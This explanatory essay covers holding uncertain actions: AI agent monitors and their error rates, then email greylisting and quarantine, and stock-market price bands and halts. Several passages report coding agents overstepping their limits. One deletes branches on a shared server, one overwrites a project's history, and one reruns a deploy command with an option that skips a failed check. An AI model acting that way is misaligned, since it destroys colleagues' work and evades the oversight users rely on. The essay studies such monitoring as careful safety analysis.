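# Holding uncertain AI agent actions instead of approving or refusing them

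## What it means to hold an action

An AI agent carries out a task by taking actions such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Many agents work under a monitor, which is a program or second model that judges each proposed action before it takes effect. The simplest monitors either approve an action or refuse it. Holding an action means doing neither for the time being. The action does not take full effect, but nobody has finally refused it. Mail servers, stock exchanges and Wikipedia held doubtful actions before there were AI agents.

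Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's internal incident log. A user asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work within a software project. Programmers keep some branches only on their own machines and others on a shared server, where colleagues use them too. The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern to pick out the old ones, and issued a command to delete them. It is unclear from the request whether the user wanted this or meant only the branches on their own machine.

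If the monitor approves the action but the user meant the local branches, a colleague's unfinished work disappears from the server. Anyone who still has a copy can restore it in a minute. Otherwise, the work may be gone, and its author may not notice for weeks.

If the monitor refuses and the user did mean the server, the old branches stay, which is a smaller but real loss. TimeToBuildBob reports in a project blog post, *Cleaning 750 Stale Branches Across 5 Repos*, that 500 leftover branches add seconds to every download of updates and make the list of branches useless for finding anything. Needless stops also wear out the user's patience with the monitor. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. Those users were avoiding requests for approval, not refusals,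 but needless interruptions of either kind are annoying.

Anthropic chose refusal for this example because the request was vague and the deletion was destructive and irreversible. That choice is defensible, but it leaves the user with branches they may have asked the agent to remove.

### Two kinds of error and the range between them

The false negative rate is the share of harmful actions that a monitor lets through. The false positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it stops. The two rates are fractions of different totals, which matters when harm is rare. If ten of 10,000 actions are harmful, a monitor with a false positive rate of 0.4% and a false negative rate of 17% stops about eight harmful actions and forty harmless ones. Most of its stops are mistakes, even though it rarely stops anything.

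Anthropic measured both error rates for its own two-stage monitor. The fast first stage, instructed to err toward blocking, stopped 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of harmful ones. A slower second stage then reconsidered the actions the first had flagged. With both stages running, false positives fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%. The harmful set held only 52 real cases, so 17% is about nine actions, but the result fits the usual pattern, in which reducing one kind of error in a given monitor increases the other.

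A monitor typically gives each action something like a score, and its operator chooses the threshold where approval turns into refusal. The monitor makes few mistakes on actions that score far from the threshold. Near it, harmful and harmless actions receive much the same scores, so moving the threshold only trades wrongful approvals for wrongful refusals, or the reverse. The option to hold an action lets the operator set two thresholds and hold the actions that score between them. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) traces this idea to Chow's work of 1957 and 1970 on classifiers that may reject a case instead of labelling it.

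Besides a middling score, high uncertainty or the potential for serious harm can also be a reason to hold an action. *Agentic SABRE* (2026), a design for detecting ransomware, measures uncertainty alongside the score. It automatically contains a program only if the score is very high and the uncertainty is low. It sends a program to a human analyst if the score is fairly high, or if the uncertainty is high whatever the score, and lets the rest run. An unfamiliar program with a low score therefore still reaches an analyst. In *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026), the worse an action could be, the more confidence the agent needs before acting alone. Deleting branches on a shared server would require more confidence than deleting them on a laptop.

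### Four ways to hold the branch deletion

In deferral, the decision passes to another reviewer, human or machine. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) calls this escalation, in which the agent stops until a person, an agent with more authority or an outside workflow has answered. For the branches, the reviewer would receive the list of names and be asked whether to delete them from the server. The user is the obvious reviewer because they know what they meant, though a branch's author may know better whether the work on it is finished. A second model answers faster, but if it sees only the same four-word request, it knows no more than the agent about what the user meant.

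Sandboxed execution runs the action in an isolated environment where the operator can discard its effects. Here the system would copy the repository, run the deletion on the copy and compare the two. The comparison might show that most of the branches contain work already merged into the main project, while three contain work that exists nowhere else. But if an automated build on the real server depends on one of the branches, a copy without that build will not show it breaking. After the trial, a person or system still has to decide whether to run the deletion on the real repository.

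Delayed commit prepares the effect but makes it final only after a set time or a further signal. The word "commit" comes from databases. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, described a transaction as a group of actions that either all take effect (commit) or leave no effects (abort). Gray separated actions that the system can undo from "real" ones that it cannot, such as a cash dispenser paying out. According to lecture slides on the paper, also titled *The Transaction Concept*, systems usually put off real actions until the commit. A server could apply this to the branches by hiding them for a week, telling their authors, and deleting them only if nobody objects. *Toward a Science of Intent* gives an everyday example, in which an agent places a hold on an air fare without buying the ticket.

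Abstention means that the monitor returns no verdict and a default fixed in advance applies. The branches stay if the default is to block and are deleted if it is to allow. Unlike deferral, abstention doesn't send the case to anyone else. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) makes the same distinction in machine learning, between models that hand a case to an expert and models that decline to answer without assuming an expert is available.

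A monitor can abstain for mundane reasons. In the tests of *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), a monitor called PolicyGuard was limited to four tokens of output (a token is a word or a piece of one), and 67 of its 160 answers were invalid. Systems therefore need a default for abstentions set in advance, and standards do not always supply one. OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft standard for access control, adds the results "Indeterminate" and "NotApplicable" to permit and deny, but it does not define how the most basic type of enforcement program should behave after either of these added results.

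Blocking by default can also make a monitor look better than it is. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) took requests that Claude Code had sent to its monitor and resent them to a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5. Misses fell from 10 of 24 harmful actions to 1, but the whole improvement came from the default. The stronger model refused all 197 requests from the monitor's second stage, and Claude Code blocks an action when it receives no verdict. False blocks rose from 23 to 134 of 224 authorised actions.

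### Uncertain effects and uncertain permission

It is unclear both what the branch deletion will do (which branches match the pattern, whose they are, whether other copies exist) and whether the user authorised it. Anthropic distinguishes an honest mistake about effects, such as deleting a branch the agent wrongly believes is its own, from "overeager" behaviour, in which the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve.

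More facts about the repository can settle the first doubt. Anthropic, for example, has since given its monitor the repository's current state before commands that could discard unsaved work. The second doubt is harder to settle. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. In one case, a user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, a proposed set of changes), and the monitor took this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

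Experiments with agents also support this. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless tasks with and without a statement of what the user consented to. Claude Code took out-of-scope actions in 0.0% of runs with the statement and 17.1% without it. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied how clearly an instruction named its target, over 69 routine tasks that included deleting old branches. When the instruction named the target exactly, 67.9% of the runs in which the agent acted did the right thing and nothing more. With the vaguest wording, the figure was 8.6%, and three quarters of those runs affected a wrong object. Moving the task from a contained setting to a shared or production one hardly changed how often agents acted (65.5% of runs against 64.0%). The models in this second study, including Claude Haiku 4.5, are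 well behind the best of late 2026, so these rates may be out of date. Still, an agent that acts just as readily when the stakes are higher needs an external check to slow it down in those cases.

*Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* compares the two doubts most directly. It tested the monitors of three coding products on the same recorded actions with and without a statement of what the user had authorised. For OpenAI's Codex, the statement cut misses from 92% to between 20% and 26%, and false blocks from 10% to 3%. Both errors also fell for the other two products. Giving monitors more information about the target instead cut false blocks from 25% to 16% but left misses almost unchanged, at 58% before and 59% after. The samples are small, with 24, 84 and 35 out-of-scope actions for the three products. Results also varied by model, as the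 extra information about the target helped Claude Sonnet 5 catch more but made GPT-5.6 Luna miss more.

This is why a sandbox helps with uncertain effects but hardly at all with uncertain permission. Ji and colleagues ran every task in an isolated container and compared its state before and after, much as a sandboxing monitor would. But to tell a correct deletion from a wrong one, they also needed a list, written by hand in advance, of the objects the user meant the agent to change. A deployed monitor can make the same comparison but has no such list. Someone, usually the user, has to supply it, which requires a deferral or at least a delay long enough for them to object.

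Resolving one of the two doubts can affect the other. A user who learns that three of the branches contain the only copy of someone's work may no longer want the deletion, even if they had meant the server. A sandbox run can therefore give a reviewer a better-informed question, but the reviewer still has to answer it.

### Six questions to ask of any hold

A hold is worthwhile only when the harm it prevents outweighs the delay and the work of reviewing the action. Six questions help identify these benefits and drawbacks, for both AI agents and older systems.

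1. What triggers the hold? It may be a score, a type of action or a gap in the record. Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, a proposed specification for controlling agents, requires a hold when a rule needs information that the session does not contain, when two rules of equal priority conflict, or when confidence, if the system measures it, falls below a set level.

2. What new information arrives during it? A week's delay on the branches is worth something if their authors hear about it. If nobody tells them, the same deletion happens a week later with no better grounds.

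3. Who decides? The user can say what they meant by "old branches", but may have no right to give away a colleague's work.

4. What is the expiry default, the thing that happens when time runs out and nobody has decided? Errico requires refusal by default and forbids letting an action through because a timer expired. The week's notice on the branches works the other way round, since silence there ends in deletion. An approval can expire too, in effect: if a colleague adds work to a branch after the user agrees to delete it, the approval is stale, because it was for circumstances that no longer hold.

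5. Who pays for the wait? The user does, and so does the reviewer, whose attention is limited. Other actions may have to wait as well. Under Errico's rules, an action that depends on the result of a held one must also wait, while unrelated actions should go ahead. Once the number of held actions in a session passes a limit, the system refuses further ones instead of letting the pile grow.

6. How can the held party go elsewhere? An agent might reach the same outcome by another command, and a user might turn the monitor off. In another case from Anthropic's log, a command to deploy software failed a preliminary check, and the agent ran it again with an option that skipped the check.

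## Email: temporary rejection and quarantine

Mail servers receive many messages from senders they have no record of, and many of these are spam. Operators have two main ways to hold such mail. With greylisting, the server temporarily rejects a message and accepts it if the sender tries again after a few minutes. With quarantine, the server accepts the message but keeps it out of the recipient's mailbox until someone releases it or the holding period ends.

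### How greylisting works

Servers pass mail to each other through a protocol called SMTP, in which the receiving server answers each step with a numeric code. Codes beginning with 5 mean a permanent failure, while those beginning with 4 mean a temporary one, such as an overloaded server, after which the sender should try again. *Email Greylisting* (Kucherawy and Crocker, 2012), also called RFC 6647, describes a four-step procedure in which operators use the temporary code against spam. It is a standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical rules for the Internet.

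1. An unknown server offers a message. The receiving server records the sender's IP address (its numeric address on the Internet), the return address and the first recipient.
2. The receiving server answers with a temporary failure code.
3. An ordinary mail server keeps the message in its queue and tries again later. Much spam software moves on to the next address on its list, because spammers care more about volume than about any one delivery.
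4. If the same combination of addresses comes back within a set period, the receiving server accepts the message and stops greylisting that IP address.

Greylisting is a delayed commit in which the sender's retry is the further signal. Nobody inspects the message, and the receiving server usually rejects it temporarily before its text has arrived. If the sender never retries, the message is never delivered, so the expiry default is refusal. The test works only while spammers and ordinary senders react differently to a delay. It would reveal little about an AI agent, which may well repeat a command after a temporary error whether or not the command is harmless.

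Kucherawy and Crocker recommend accepting a retry that comes between one minute and 24 hours after the first attempt. A later retry counts as a new first attempt. Some operators set the minimum higher than a minute, but Kucherawy and Crocker doubt that this helps. They also recommend keeping the record of an IP address for at least a week after its last traffic. Once the record lapses, the sender has to pass the test again, in case the address has changed hands. If records lapse too soon, a small firm that writes once a month faces the delay every time, but if they last too long, a spammer can start a new campaign from an address that passed the test long ago.

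Kucherawy and Crocker would exempt three groups from the test: large email providers that are certain to retry, legitimate senders whose software handles greylisting badly, and anyone who has already logged in to the receiving system. With these exemptions, they expect the delay to affect only a small proportion of mail. However, exempt senders have privileged access to every mailbox on the system, which attackers can try to exploit.

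Legitimate mail can fail the test. A large organisation may retry from a different server, whose IP address makes it look like a new sender. A receiving organisation with two servers may greylist the same message twice if the servers do not share records. Some faulty software treats the temporary code as a permanent rejection and returns the message to its author. A mailing list that gets such a response may drop the subscriber.

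### How much spam greylisting stopped

Early users of greylisting reported large effects. OpenBSD's *Effectiveness of Greylisting*, a slide by an administrator who had installed the method at many sites, including the University of Alberta, reports a 50 to 65% drop in mail connections. In *Greylisting still works*, Levine (2011) reports from one mail server's logs that 294,812 of about 432,000 greylisted hosts (68%) never retried over a year. In one then-recent week, 12,121 of about 24,500 (49%) never retried. Levine attributed the difference to the shutdown, during that year, of several botnets (networks of infected computers under one operator's control) that did not retry.

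These counts show how many senders gave up, but not how many of them were spammers, because a legitimate server that failed to retry would appear in the same row. The counts also cover hosts rather than messages, so they give neither error rate.

Supporters of greylisting also argued that by the time a spammer retries, other servers may have reported the address to a blacklist. *More on Greylisting still works*, Levine's follow-up a month later, tests this on a week's log of 10,616 addresses. Of these, 35.8% never retried and 31.5% retried only within the first minute, which was too soon to count. Only 5.3% were on a blacklist when they returned, and Levine thought even this figure was probably too high. Greylisting therefore worked almost entirely because spammers did not retry properly. A reader commenting on CircleID's copy of the post, *Greylisting Still Works*, objected that Levine had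 not reported how long the successful senders waited. If most returned after five minutes, blacklists had little time to react. But the few spammers that blacklists caught later were mostly caught hours or days later, which is longer than any operator could reasonably delay all unfamiliar mail.

For *Measuring the Role of Greylisting and Nolisting in Fighting Spam* (2016), Pagani, De Astis and colleagues collected 11 samples of spam software from four malware families that together sent 93% of botnet spam in 2014, or about 70% of all spam. They ran each sample on an isolated Windows machine and redirected its mail to their own greylisting server. They repeated the run with the server's minimum wait set to five seconds, five minutes and six hours.

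Cutwail and two versions of Darkmailer, which accounted for about 43% of the world's spam, never delivered a message. Kelihos, the fourth family, delivered mail at every setting. It waited at least five minutes before retrying, which is also the default wait in the greylisting program Postgrey, so its makers had probably planned for greylisting. When the wait was six hours, Kelihos retried in bursts after about five minutes, 80 minutes and a day. The team tested only eleven samples, including just one of each Darkmailer version, but samples from the same family all behaved alike.

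The same study found that greylisting can delay mail by much more than the minimum wait, because the sender decides when to retry. On a Milan department's server with a five-minute minimum, only half of the greylisted messages arrived within ten minutes, and some took more than 50 minutes. That log mixes spam with legitimate mail, so Pagani and colleagues also sent test messages from ten webmail providers to a server with a six-hour minimum and no exemptions. Messages from eight providers arrived, but AOL stopped retrying after about half an hour and QQ after about three and a half hours. Five of the ten providers switched between IP addresses, and Gmail used seven for a single message. The test exaggerates the losses, since hardly any operator would impose a six-hour wait, but it shows why large providers need exemptions.

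The researchers concluded that a very short minimum wait is probably best, since a longer one delays legitimate mail without stopping Kelihos. Levine's log is evidence against making the wait too short, because nearly a third of the addresses in it failed only by retrying within a minute, and some of them would have passed a five-second minimum. Kucherawy and Crocker's one-minute minimum fits both sets of results.

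### Whether greylisting still works

Some spammers began to adapt early, but adaptation was slow and uneven, even though retrying is not technically difficult. In July 2006 a reader commenting on *Killing That Spam With Postgrey And Postfix* (2006) reported that bulk spammers were resending their messages after a short interval. Spam at the reader's site had dropped sharply after it installed greylisting, but had since returned almost to its old level. Yet most of the hosts that Levine greylisted five years later still gave up, as did Cutwail, the largest spam botnet, in 2014.

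The 2015 experiments by Pagani and colleagues appear to be the latest controlled measurement. More recent evidence consists mostly of administrators' opinions. On the NetBSD-Users mailing list in October 2024, Greg Woods called greylisting counterproductive and said that spammers had adapted long ago. Hauke Fath replied that Fath's server log still showed plenty of bots that try only once. Woods doubted that a log could prove this. While greylisting is on, an administrator cannot tell whether a returning bot is retrying the old message or sending a new one.

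As a partial remedy, Kucherawy and Crocker suggest letting all mail through, recording which messages greylisting would have delayed, and checking how many of them were spam. But a sender whose message gets through has no reason to retry, so an operator cannot learn this way which senders would have given up. To find out, the operator would have to greylist a random share of unknown senders and compare them with the rest.

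Delays also cause more trouble than they used to. Woods pointed to the verification emails that many services now send, some of which expire within minutes. A traveller who has to confirm a changed flight on the way to the airport cannot wait for the sending server to retry.

Hansteen (2025) still uses greylisting, and learns more about senders during the wait by using spamtraps, which are invented addresses that no genuine correspondent would write to. A greylisted sender that tries one goes onto a blocklist for 24 hours. Hansteen had 5.6 million spamtraps by August 2025. Hansteen values the method because it takes little work, but the number of traps doesn't measure the share of spam it stops. Hansteen also describes how far email has moved to a few large providers. Spam sent through those providers' own servers would pass a greylisting test, because the servers retry properly.

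### Quarantine in Microsoft Defender

Quarantine can hold a suspicious message even when its sender would retry after a temporary rejection. Microsoft Defender, which filters mail for organisations that use Microsoft 365, sorts suspicious messages by type and by how confident the filter is. An administrator can keep the default settings or choose one of two stricter presets, Standard and Strict. The table combines Microsoft's recommended settings with recipients' default rights, as described in Microsoft's guide for recipients.

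| Verdict | Default | Standard | Strict | Recipient's rights in quarantine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk mail | Junk folder | Junk folder | Quarantine | View and release |
| Spam | Junk folder | Junk folder | Quarantine | View and release |
| High-confidence spam | Junk folder | Quarantine | Quarantine | View and release |
| Phishing | Junk folder or quarantine, depending on how the administrator created the policy | Quarantine | Quarantine | View and release |
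| High-confidence phishing | Quarantine | Quarantine | Quarantine | None |
| Malware | Quarantine | Quarantine | Quarantine | None |

The junk folder is a milder hold than quarantine because recipients can open it whenever they like. For quarantined messages, the administrator decides whether recipients can release a message themselves, only request its release, or do neither. A request alerts the administrators, who approve or deny it. For malware and high-confidence phishing, recipients can at most request release, even if an administrator has given them the right to release messages themselves, according to Microsoft's *Quarantine policies in cloud organizations*. By default, recipients cannot see these messages, so they can request one only if they learn of it some other way.

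Recipients decide whether to release nuisance messages, since they know which newsletters and invoices to expect. An administrator decides when one mistaken release could infect the whole organisation, but may not know whether the recipient was waiting for the message.

Recipients also need to know that a message has been quarantined. Defender can send them a list of their quarantined mail every four hours, daily or weekly, but two of its four default quarantine policies send no notices. One of these covers messages that recipients cannot see. The other lets recipients view and release their mail, but they have to check the quarantine without being reminded.

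Mail caught by the spam and phishing filters stays in quarantine for 15 days by default and for 30 days under the Standard and Strict presets. Administrators can choose any period from 1 to 30 days in their own policies. Microsoft's *Quarantined email messages in EOP and Defender for Office 365* gives a fixed 30 days for malware. Microsoft extended that period from 15 days because customers wanted more time to examine what the filter caught, according to a Microsoft notice reproduced by Petri. When the period ends, Defender deletes the message, and neither the recipient nor an administrator can recover it.

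### DMARC and the domain owner's wishes

A sender can easily put someone else's address in the From line of an email. DMARC is a standard that lets the owner of a domain, such as example.com, state how receivers should treat mail that uses the domain in its From line but fails authentication. It relies on two older methods. SPF lists the servers that may send mail for a domain, and DKIM adds a cryptographic signature. A message passes DMARC if either method confirms the domain in the From line. *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026) reports that the current version appeared on 20 May 2026.

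The IETF standard offers the owner three settings for mail that fails. "None" expresses no preference. "Quarantine" means the owner considers the message suspicious but possibly valid. "Reject" means the owner considers the failure a clear sign of misuse.

The receiver still makes the final decision. Under the current standard, it must not reject a message solely because the domain owner chose "reject". If it has no other information, it must treat the message as if the owner had chosen "quarantine", which turns a refusal into a hold. This rule exists because legitimate mail often fails DMARC after passing through a mailing list or a forwarding address. Rejecting mail from a list can also get the recipient unsubscribed, because the list's software treats the rejection as a sign that the address no longer works.

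According to the standard, few receivers take such precautions, and this advice is unlikely to change that. Mailing lists have instead worked around the check for about ten years, for example by replacing the author's address in the From line with the list's own.

A receiver may also get no DMARC result if a temporary fault stops it from looking up the domain owner's record. This is an abstention, and the receiver chooses the default under the standard. It can deliver the message or return a temporary failure code so that the sender tries again later, when the fault may have cleared.

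### An invoice that nobody releases

Suppose a supplier sends invoices through an outside billing service but has not set the service up to pass DMARC. The supplier's domain has a DMARC policy of quarantine, and the customer uses Defender's default settings. On 1 June the service emails an invoice, payable within 30 days. Defender classifies the message as spoofed and quarantines it.

The customer's bookkeeper is allowed to view the invoice and release it, but under the default policy for spoofed mail Defender sends no notice, so the bookkeeper has no reason to look in quarantine. On 16 June Defender deletes the message. On 2 July the supplier writes to ask about the overdue payment, and the bookkeeper can't find the invoice in the inbox, the junk folder or quarantine.

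The supplier can resend the invoice, though the new copy will probably be quarantined too unless someone fixes the billing service or makes an exception. The result is a late payment and some irritation. If the email had instead contained an offer that had to be accepted by 15 June, the recipient would have permanently lost the chance to accept it.

Even if kept for 30 days, the message with the invoice would have expired on 1 July, the day before the supplier's reminder. A daily notice would have reached the bookkeeper by about 2 June.

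Setiaji (2024) asked on Microsoft's support forum how to find a harmless message that had gone into quarantine more than 30 days earlier. A Microsoft employee answered that expired messages cannot be recovered.

### Testing attachments and removing delivered mail

Defender can also hold only part of a message. Its Safe Attachments feature opens attached files in a sandbox and checks what they do. With a setting called Dynamic Delivery, the recipient gets the text of the message at once, with a placeholder for the attachment, and the file follows if the test finds nothing harmful. The bookkeeper could read the supplier's covering note while the invoice was still being tested. But a sandbox can only detect harmful behaviour by the file, so it would miss a fraudster's bank account number on an otherwise ordinary invoice.

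Microsoft Defender's zero-hour auto purge, which Microsoft turns on by default for spam, phishing and malware, removes a delivered message from the inbox if a later check finds that it is harmful. Legitimate mail arrives without delay, but the recipient of a fraudulent invoice may pay it before Defender removes the message.

### How often quarantine goes wrong

An organisation deciding whether a quarantine is worthwhile would want to know what share of the held mail is legitimate and what share expires before anyone looks at it. Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions* about quarantine and Check Point's *Enhanced Retention for Emails Quarantined by Microsoft* do not give enough information to estimate either share. Check Point reports that some customers do not handle restore requests in time, but does not say how many. It sells longer storage for quarantined mail, so it has an interest in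 the problem.

Releases are a poor measure of mistakes, so an organisation can't reliably work out the rates from its own records, even though Defender logs every release. An administrator can release up to 100 messages at a time in Defender's portal, perhaps without reading each one. Microsoft also warns that other companies' security software sometimes activates the buttons in quarantine notices, which can release mail that no person has approved. Legitimate messages that nobody opens expire just as spam does, so they are never counted as mistakes. A better estimate would require someone to read a random sample of the messages that are about to expire.

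## Stock markets: price bands and trading halts

Quarantined mail can wait for weeks, but US stock exchanges hold doubtful trades for only seconds or minutes, because traders who cannot sell may lose more money the longer they wait. When a stock's price suddenly jumps, an exchange cannot tell at once whether the cause is news about the company or a mistake, such as an order with an extra zero, so it briefly restricts trading in that stock to give other buyers and sellers time to respond. If the whole market falls far enough, the exchanges stop trading in every stock.

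### How Limit Up-Limit Down works

The Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) plan is a set of rules for sudden price moves in single stocks. The exchanges drew it up after the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010. That afternoon, the Dow Jones index of 30 large US companies fell about 9% and rebounded within minutes, and some stocks traded for as little as one cent, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which exchanges wrote with advice from trading firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, approved the plan as a pilot in 2012 and permanently in 2019.

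The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) sets out the mechanism. It starts from a reference price, which is the average price of trades in the stock over the previous five minutes. The two data services that calculate it update it after 30 seconds, but only if the new figure differs from the old one by at least 1%. They then work out the lowest and highest prices at which the stock may trade:

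price band = reference price ± (reference price × percentage)

The percentage is 5% for large companies' stocks and heavily traded funds, and 10% for most others. Stocks that closed at $3 or less the day before have wider bands, since a few cents are a large share of their price. For large companies, the bands also double in the last 25 minutes of the trading day.

In the committee's example, a large company's stock has a reference price of $25.00. Five per cent of that is $1.25, so the stock may trade between $23.75 and $26.25. Suppose that many people want to sell. The lowest asking price drops to $23.75, while the highest offer from a buyer is $23.50. A seller in a hurry would accept $23.50, but the plan forbids that trade because the price is below the band.

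The stock is now in a limit state, which lasts at most 15 seconds. Trading can continue at $23.75. If buyers take all the shares on offer at that price, or the sellers withdraw them, the limit state ends and normal trading resumes. If any of those shares are still on offer after 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the company (its primary exchange) declares a five-minute pause, and trading in the stock stops everywhere. The same rules apply to buy orders when buyers push the price up to $26.25.

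During the pause, traders can look for news and change their orders. The primary exchange then holds a reopening auction, in which it tries to match the waiting buy and sell orders at a single price. According to the LULD Operating Committee, the exchange can extend the pause by another five minutes. If a pause falls in the last ten minutes of the trading day, the exchange holds its closing auction instead of a reopening auction.

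The limit state is a very short delayed commit in which the further signal comes from other traders. Nobody judges whether the $23.50 trade is reasonable. If the 15 seconds run out, the default is a longer hold rather than approval or refusal. Trading normally resumes after that hold at whatever price the auction produces, whereas Microsoft's quarantine deletes messages that nobody releases.

### What happened to the holds in 2025

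In 2025 the plan produced 97,195 limit states and 10,763 pauses. The committee calculates from these figures that 11.1% of limit states turned into pauses, compared with 11.7% in 2024. The true share may be slightly lower, because an exchange can also choose to pause a stock when the best bid or offer is outside the bands but no limit state has begun. Roughly nine in ten limit states ended within 15 seconds. If every limit state had led directly to a pause, there would have been about 86,000 more five-minute pauses.

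Pauses were rare for any one stock, with an average of 43 per trading day among roughly 10,800 securities. Stocks of smaller companies priced at $3 or more made up 41% of the securities but had about 65% of the pauses. The first 15 minutes of the day had 17% of the pauses, though they are less than 4% of trading time.

The 89% of limit states that ended quickly were not necessarily false alarms, because a limit state ends when the shares at the limit price are sold or withdrawn for any reason. In the example, a buyer may take all the shares at $23.75 because the stock really is worth more, and the price soon returns to $25. The buyer may also be making a mistake. Those purchases then enter the five-minute average and pull the reference price down. Once it reaches $24.00, the lower band is $22.80, and the stock can fall further without a pause. A seller may also withdraw an order because it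 was an error, in which case the alarm was justified and the 15 seconds were enough to fix the problem.

A pause doesn't prove that the alarm was right, either. If the company has just announced a large loss, the lower price is correct and the pause only delays it. To estimate the error rates, someone would have to check whether prices returned to their earlier level after each hold, and even then later news could have moved them. The committee counts holds but does not sort them by what prices did afterward. It bases its conclusion that the bands need no adjustment on how often and where holds happen, not on how many were mistaken.

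### The morning of 24 August 2015

The plan holds each stock separately, but traders often use the price of one security to judge another. For example, an exchange-traded fund owns a collection of stocks, and its own shares trade on an exchange. Professional traders keep the fund's price close to the value of its stocks by buying the fund when it is too cheap and selling it when it is too expensive. To do this, they need current prices for the stocks.

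On 24 August 2015, after a sell-off in Asia, many of those prices were missing when US markets opened. Nearly half of the stocks held by the funds had not started trading at the New York Stock Exchange's open because of safeguards against a disorderly start, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016). Fund prices fell far below what their holdings would normally justify, and 19% of exchange-traded funds lost 20% or more. The falls set off 1,278 halts under Limit Up-Limit Down, which left traders with even fewer prices to go by. Of these halts, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products (mostly funds), or about three each.

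Some investors had placed stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price falls to a chosen level, at whatever price is then available. Theodore Feight, a financial adviser, had set stops for clients at a 15% loss, but some sold at a 30% loss. His clients lost $5.5 million within three minutes of the opening. By midday prices had mostly returned to their pre-opening levels, so those who had sold at the bottom suffered most. Another adviser, Paul Schatz, wanted to buy at the low prices but could not type the orders fast enough.

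Missing prices do not explain everything that happened that morning. A large fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 index also swung widely, although all Nasdaq-listed stocks had opened on time, and 80% of exchange-traded products were never halted. The SEC's staff, who wrote the official account, did not settle on a cause. But holding some securities clearly made it harder to set prices for others. Errico's rule for AI agents, under which an action that depends on a held one must also wait, would have kept a fund closed until most of its stocks had opened. That would have protected Feight's clients, but it would also have stopped many more securities.

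### Fewer needless pauses and a more orderly reopening

One repair to the plan, Amendment 10, changed how the first reference price of the day is chosen for stocks that don't trade in the opening auction. These stocks have no auction price to start from, and a poor substitute puts the bands in the wrong place from the first minute. The current rule uses the previous day's official closing price.

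Hughes, in *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the “Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan*, found that pauses became more than 75% less frequent after the amendment. The decrease was largest in the first 30 minutes of trading, when the first reference price matters most, so the amendment probably caused much of it, though a calmer market could account for part. The exchanges got rid of most pauses by giving the monitor a better first reference price, without widening the bands or accepting more risk in the middle of the day.

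*SEC Moves to Amend Circuit Breaker Rules* (Pollackov, 2017) explains how Amendment 12, which the SEC adopted in January 2017, changed what happens after a pause. No other exchange may resume trading in a stock until its primary exchange has reopened it, unless the primary exchange has a technical fault. This gathers orders in one auction instead of scattering them over several small ones. Before the amendment, orders could trade at extreme prices in the short gap between the end of a pause and the publication of new bands, so exchanges may now set their own temporary bands for that gap.

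Pollackov, who worked for a company that sells exchange-traded funds, argued that the old rules sometimes kept a security from recovering after a sharp fall, because people willing to buy at a sensible price could not do so during a pause, and a badly run reopening could trigger another pause. The MWCB Working Group later found some support for this view in data from March 2020. Some exchanges limited how far the price could move in a reopening auction, and extended the auction if the orders would have produced a price outside that range. Exchange-traded products that reopened under this rule were less likely to be paused again within 5 or 30 minutes than those that reopened without it. The products compared were listed on different exchanges, which may differ in other ways. Nasdaq has since adopted the rule too.

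### Price bands for overnight trading

Limit Up-Limit Down was designed for the regular trading day, 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. New York time. Five exchange operators (NYSE, Nasdaq, Cboe, 24X and MEMX) plan to extend trading to 23 hours a day, five days a week (Graham, 2026, *Equity exchanges prepare for 23/5 trading on Sunday*). The longer hours are due to start on the evening of 6 December 2026 and are mostly for overseas investors (ABC News, 2026, *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday*).

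Few people trade at night, so a single large order can move a price a long way. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets out the rules for 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. They use two reference prices, the official closing price and the last ordinary-sized trade before 7:45 p.m., because companies often publish news after the close. The lower band is 20% below the lower price and the upper band is 20% above the higher one. Unlike the daytime bands, these stay fixed all night. If the $25.00 stock closed at that price and then fell to $23.00 by 7:45 p.m., it could trade overnight between $18.40 and $30.00.

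At night, trades outside a stock's price bands are blocked, but reaching a band does not start an automatic pause. If orders keep arriving outside the bands, the primary exchange can halt the stock for the rest of the overnight session. The SEC's reason is that more people will be trading in the next session. A five-minute pause at 2 a.m. would probably end with the same few traders and no better idea of the right price. An AI agent that asks for approval while its user is asleep has a similar problem, since a short hold will expire before anyone can answer.

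The bands end at 4 a.m. because many companies announce results before the market opens, and a fixed band based on the previous day's prices would block price changes that the news justifies. The exchanges call these rules a first phase and will use data from the overnight sessions to propose a permanent version. The 20% figure comes from private trading systems that already operate at night, not from a study of which width works best.

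### Halting the whole market

After US stocks fell by more than a fifth on 19 October 1987, the exchanges introduced market-wide trading halts known as circuit breakers. The same name is used for limits on repeated denials in coding agents. The thresholds for halting the market have changed several times. The first were fixed numbers of points on the Dow Jones index, so the percentage fall needed to trigger a halt shrank as the market rose.

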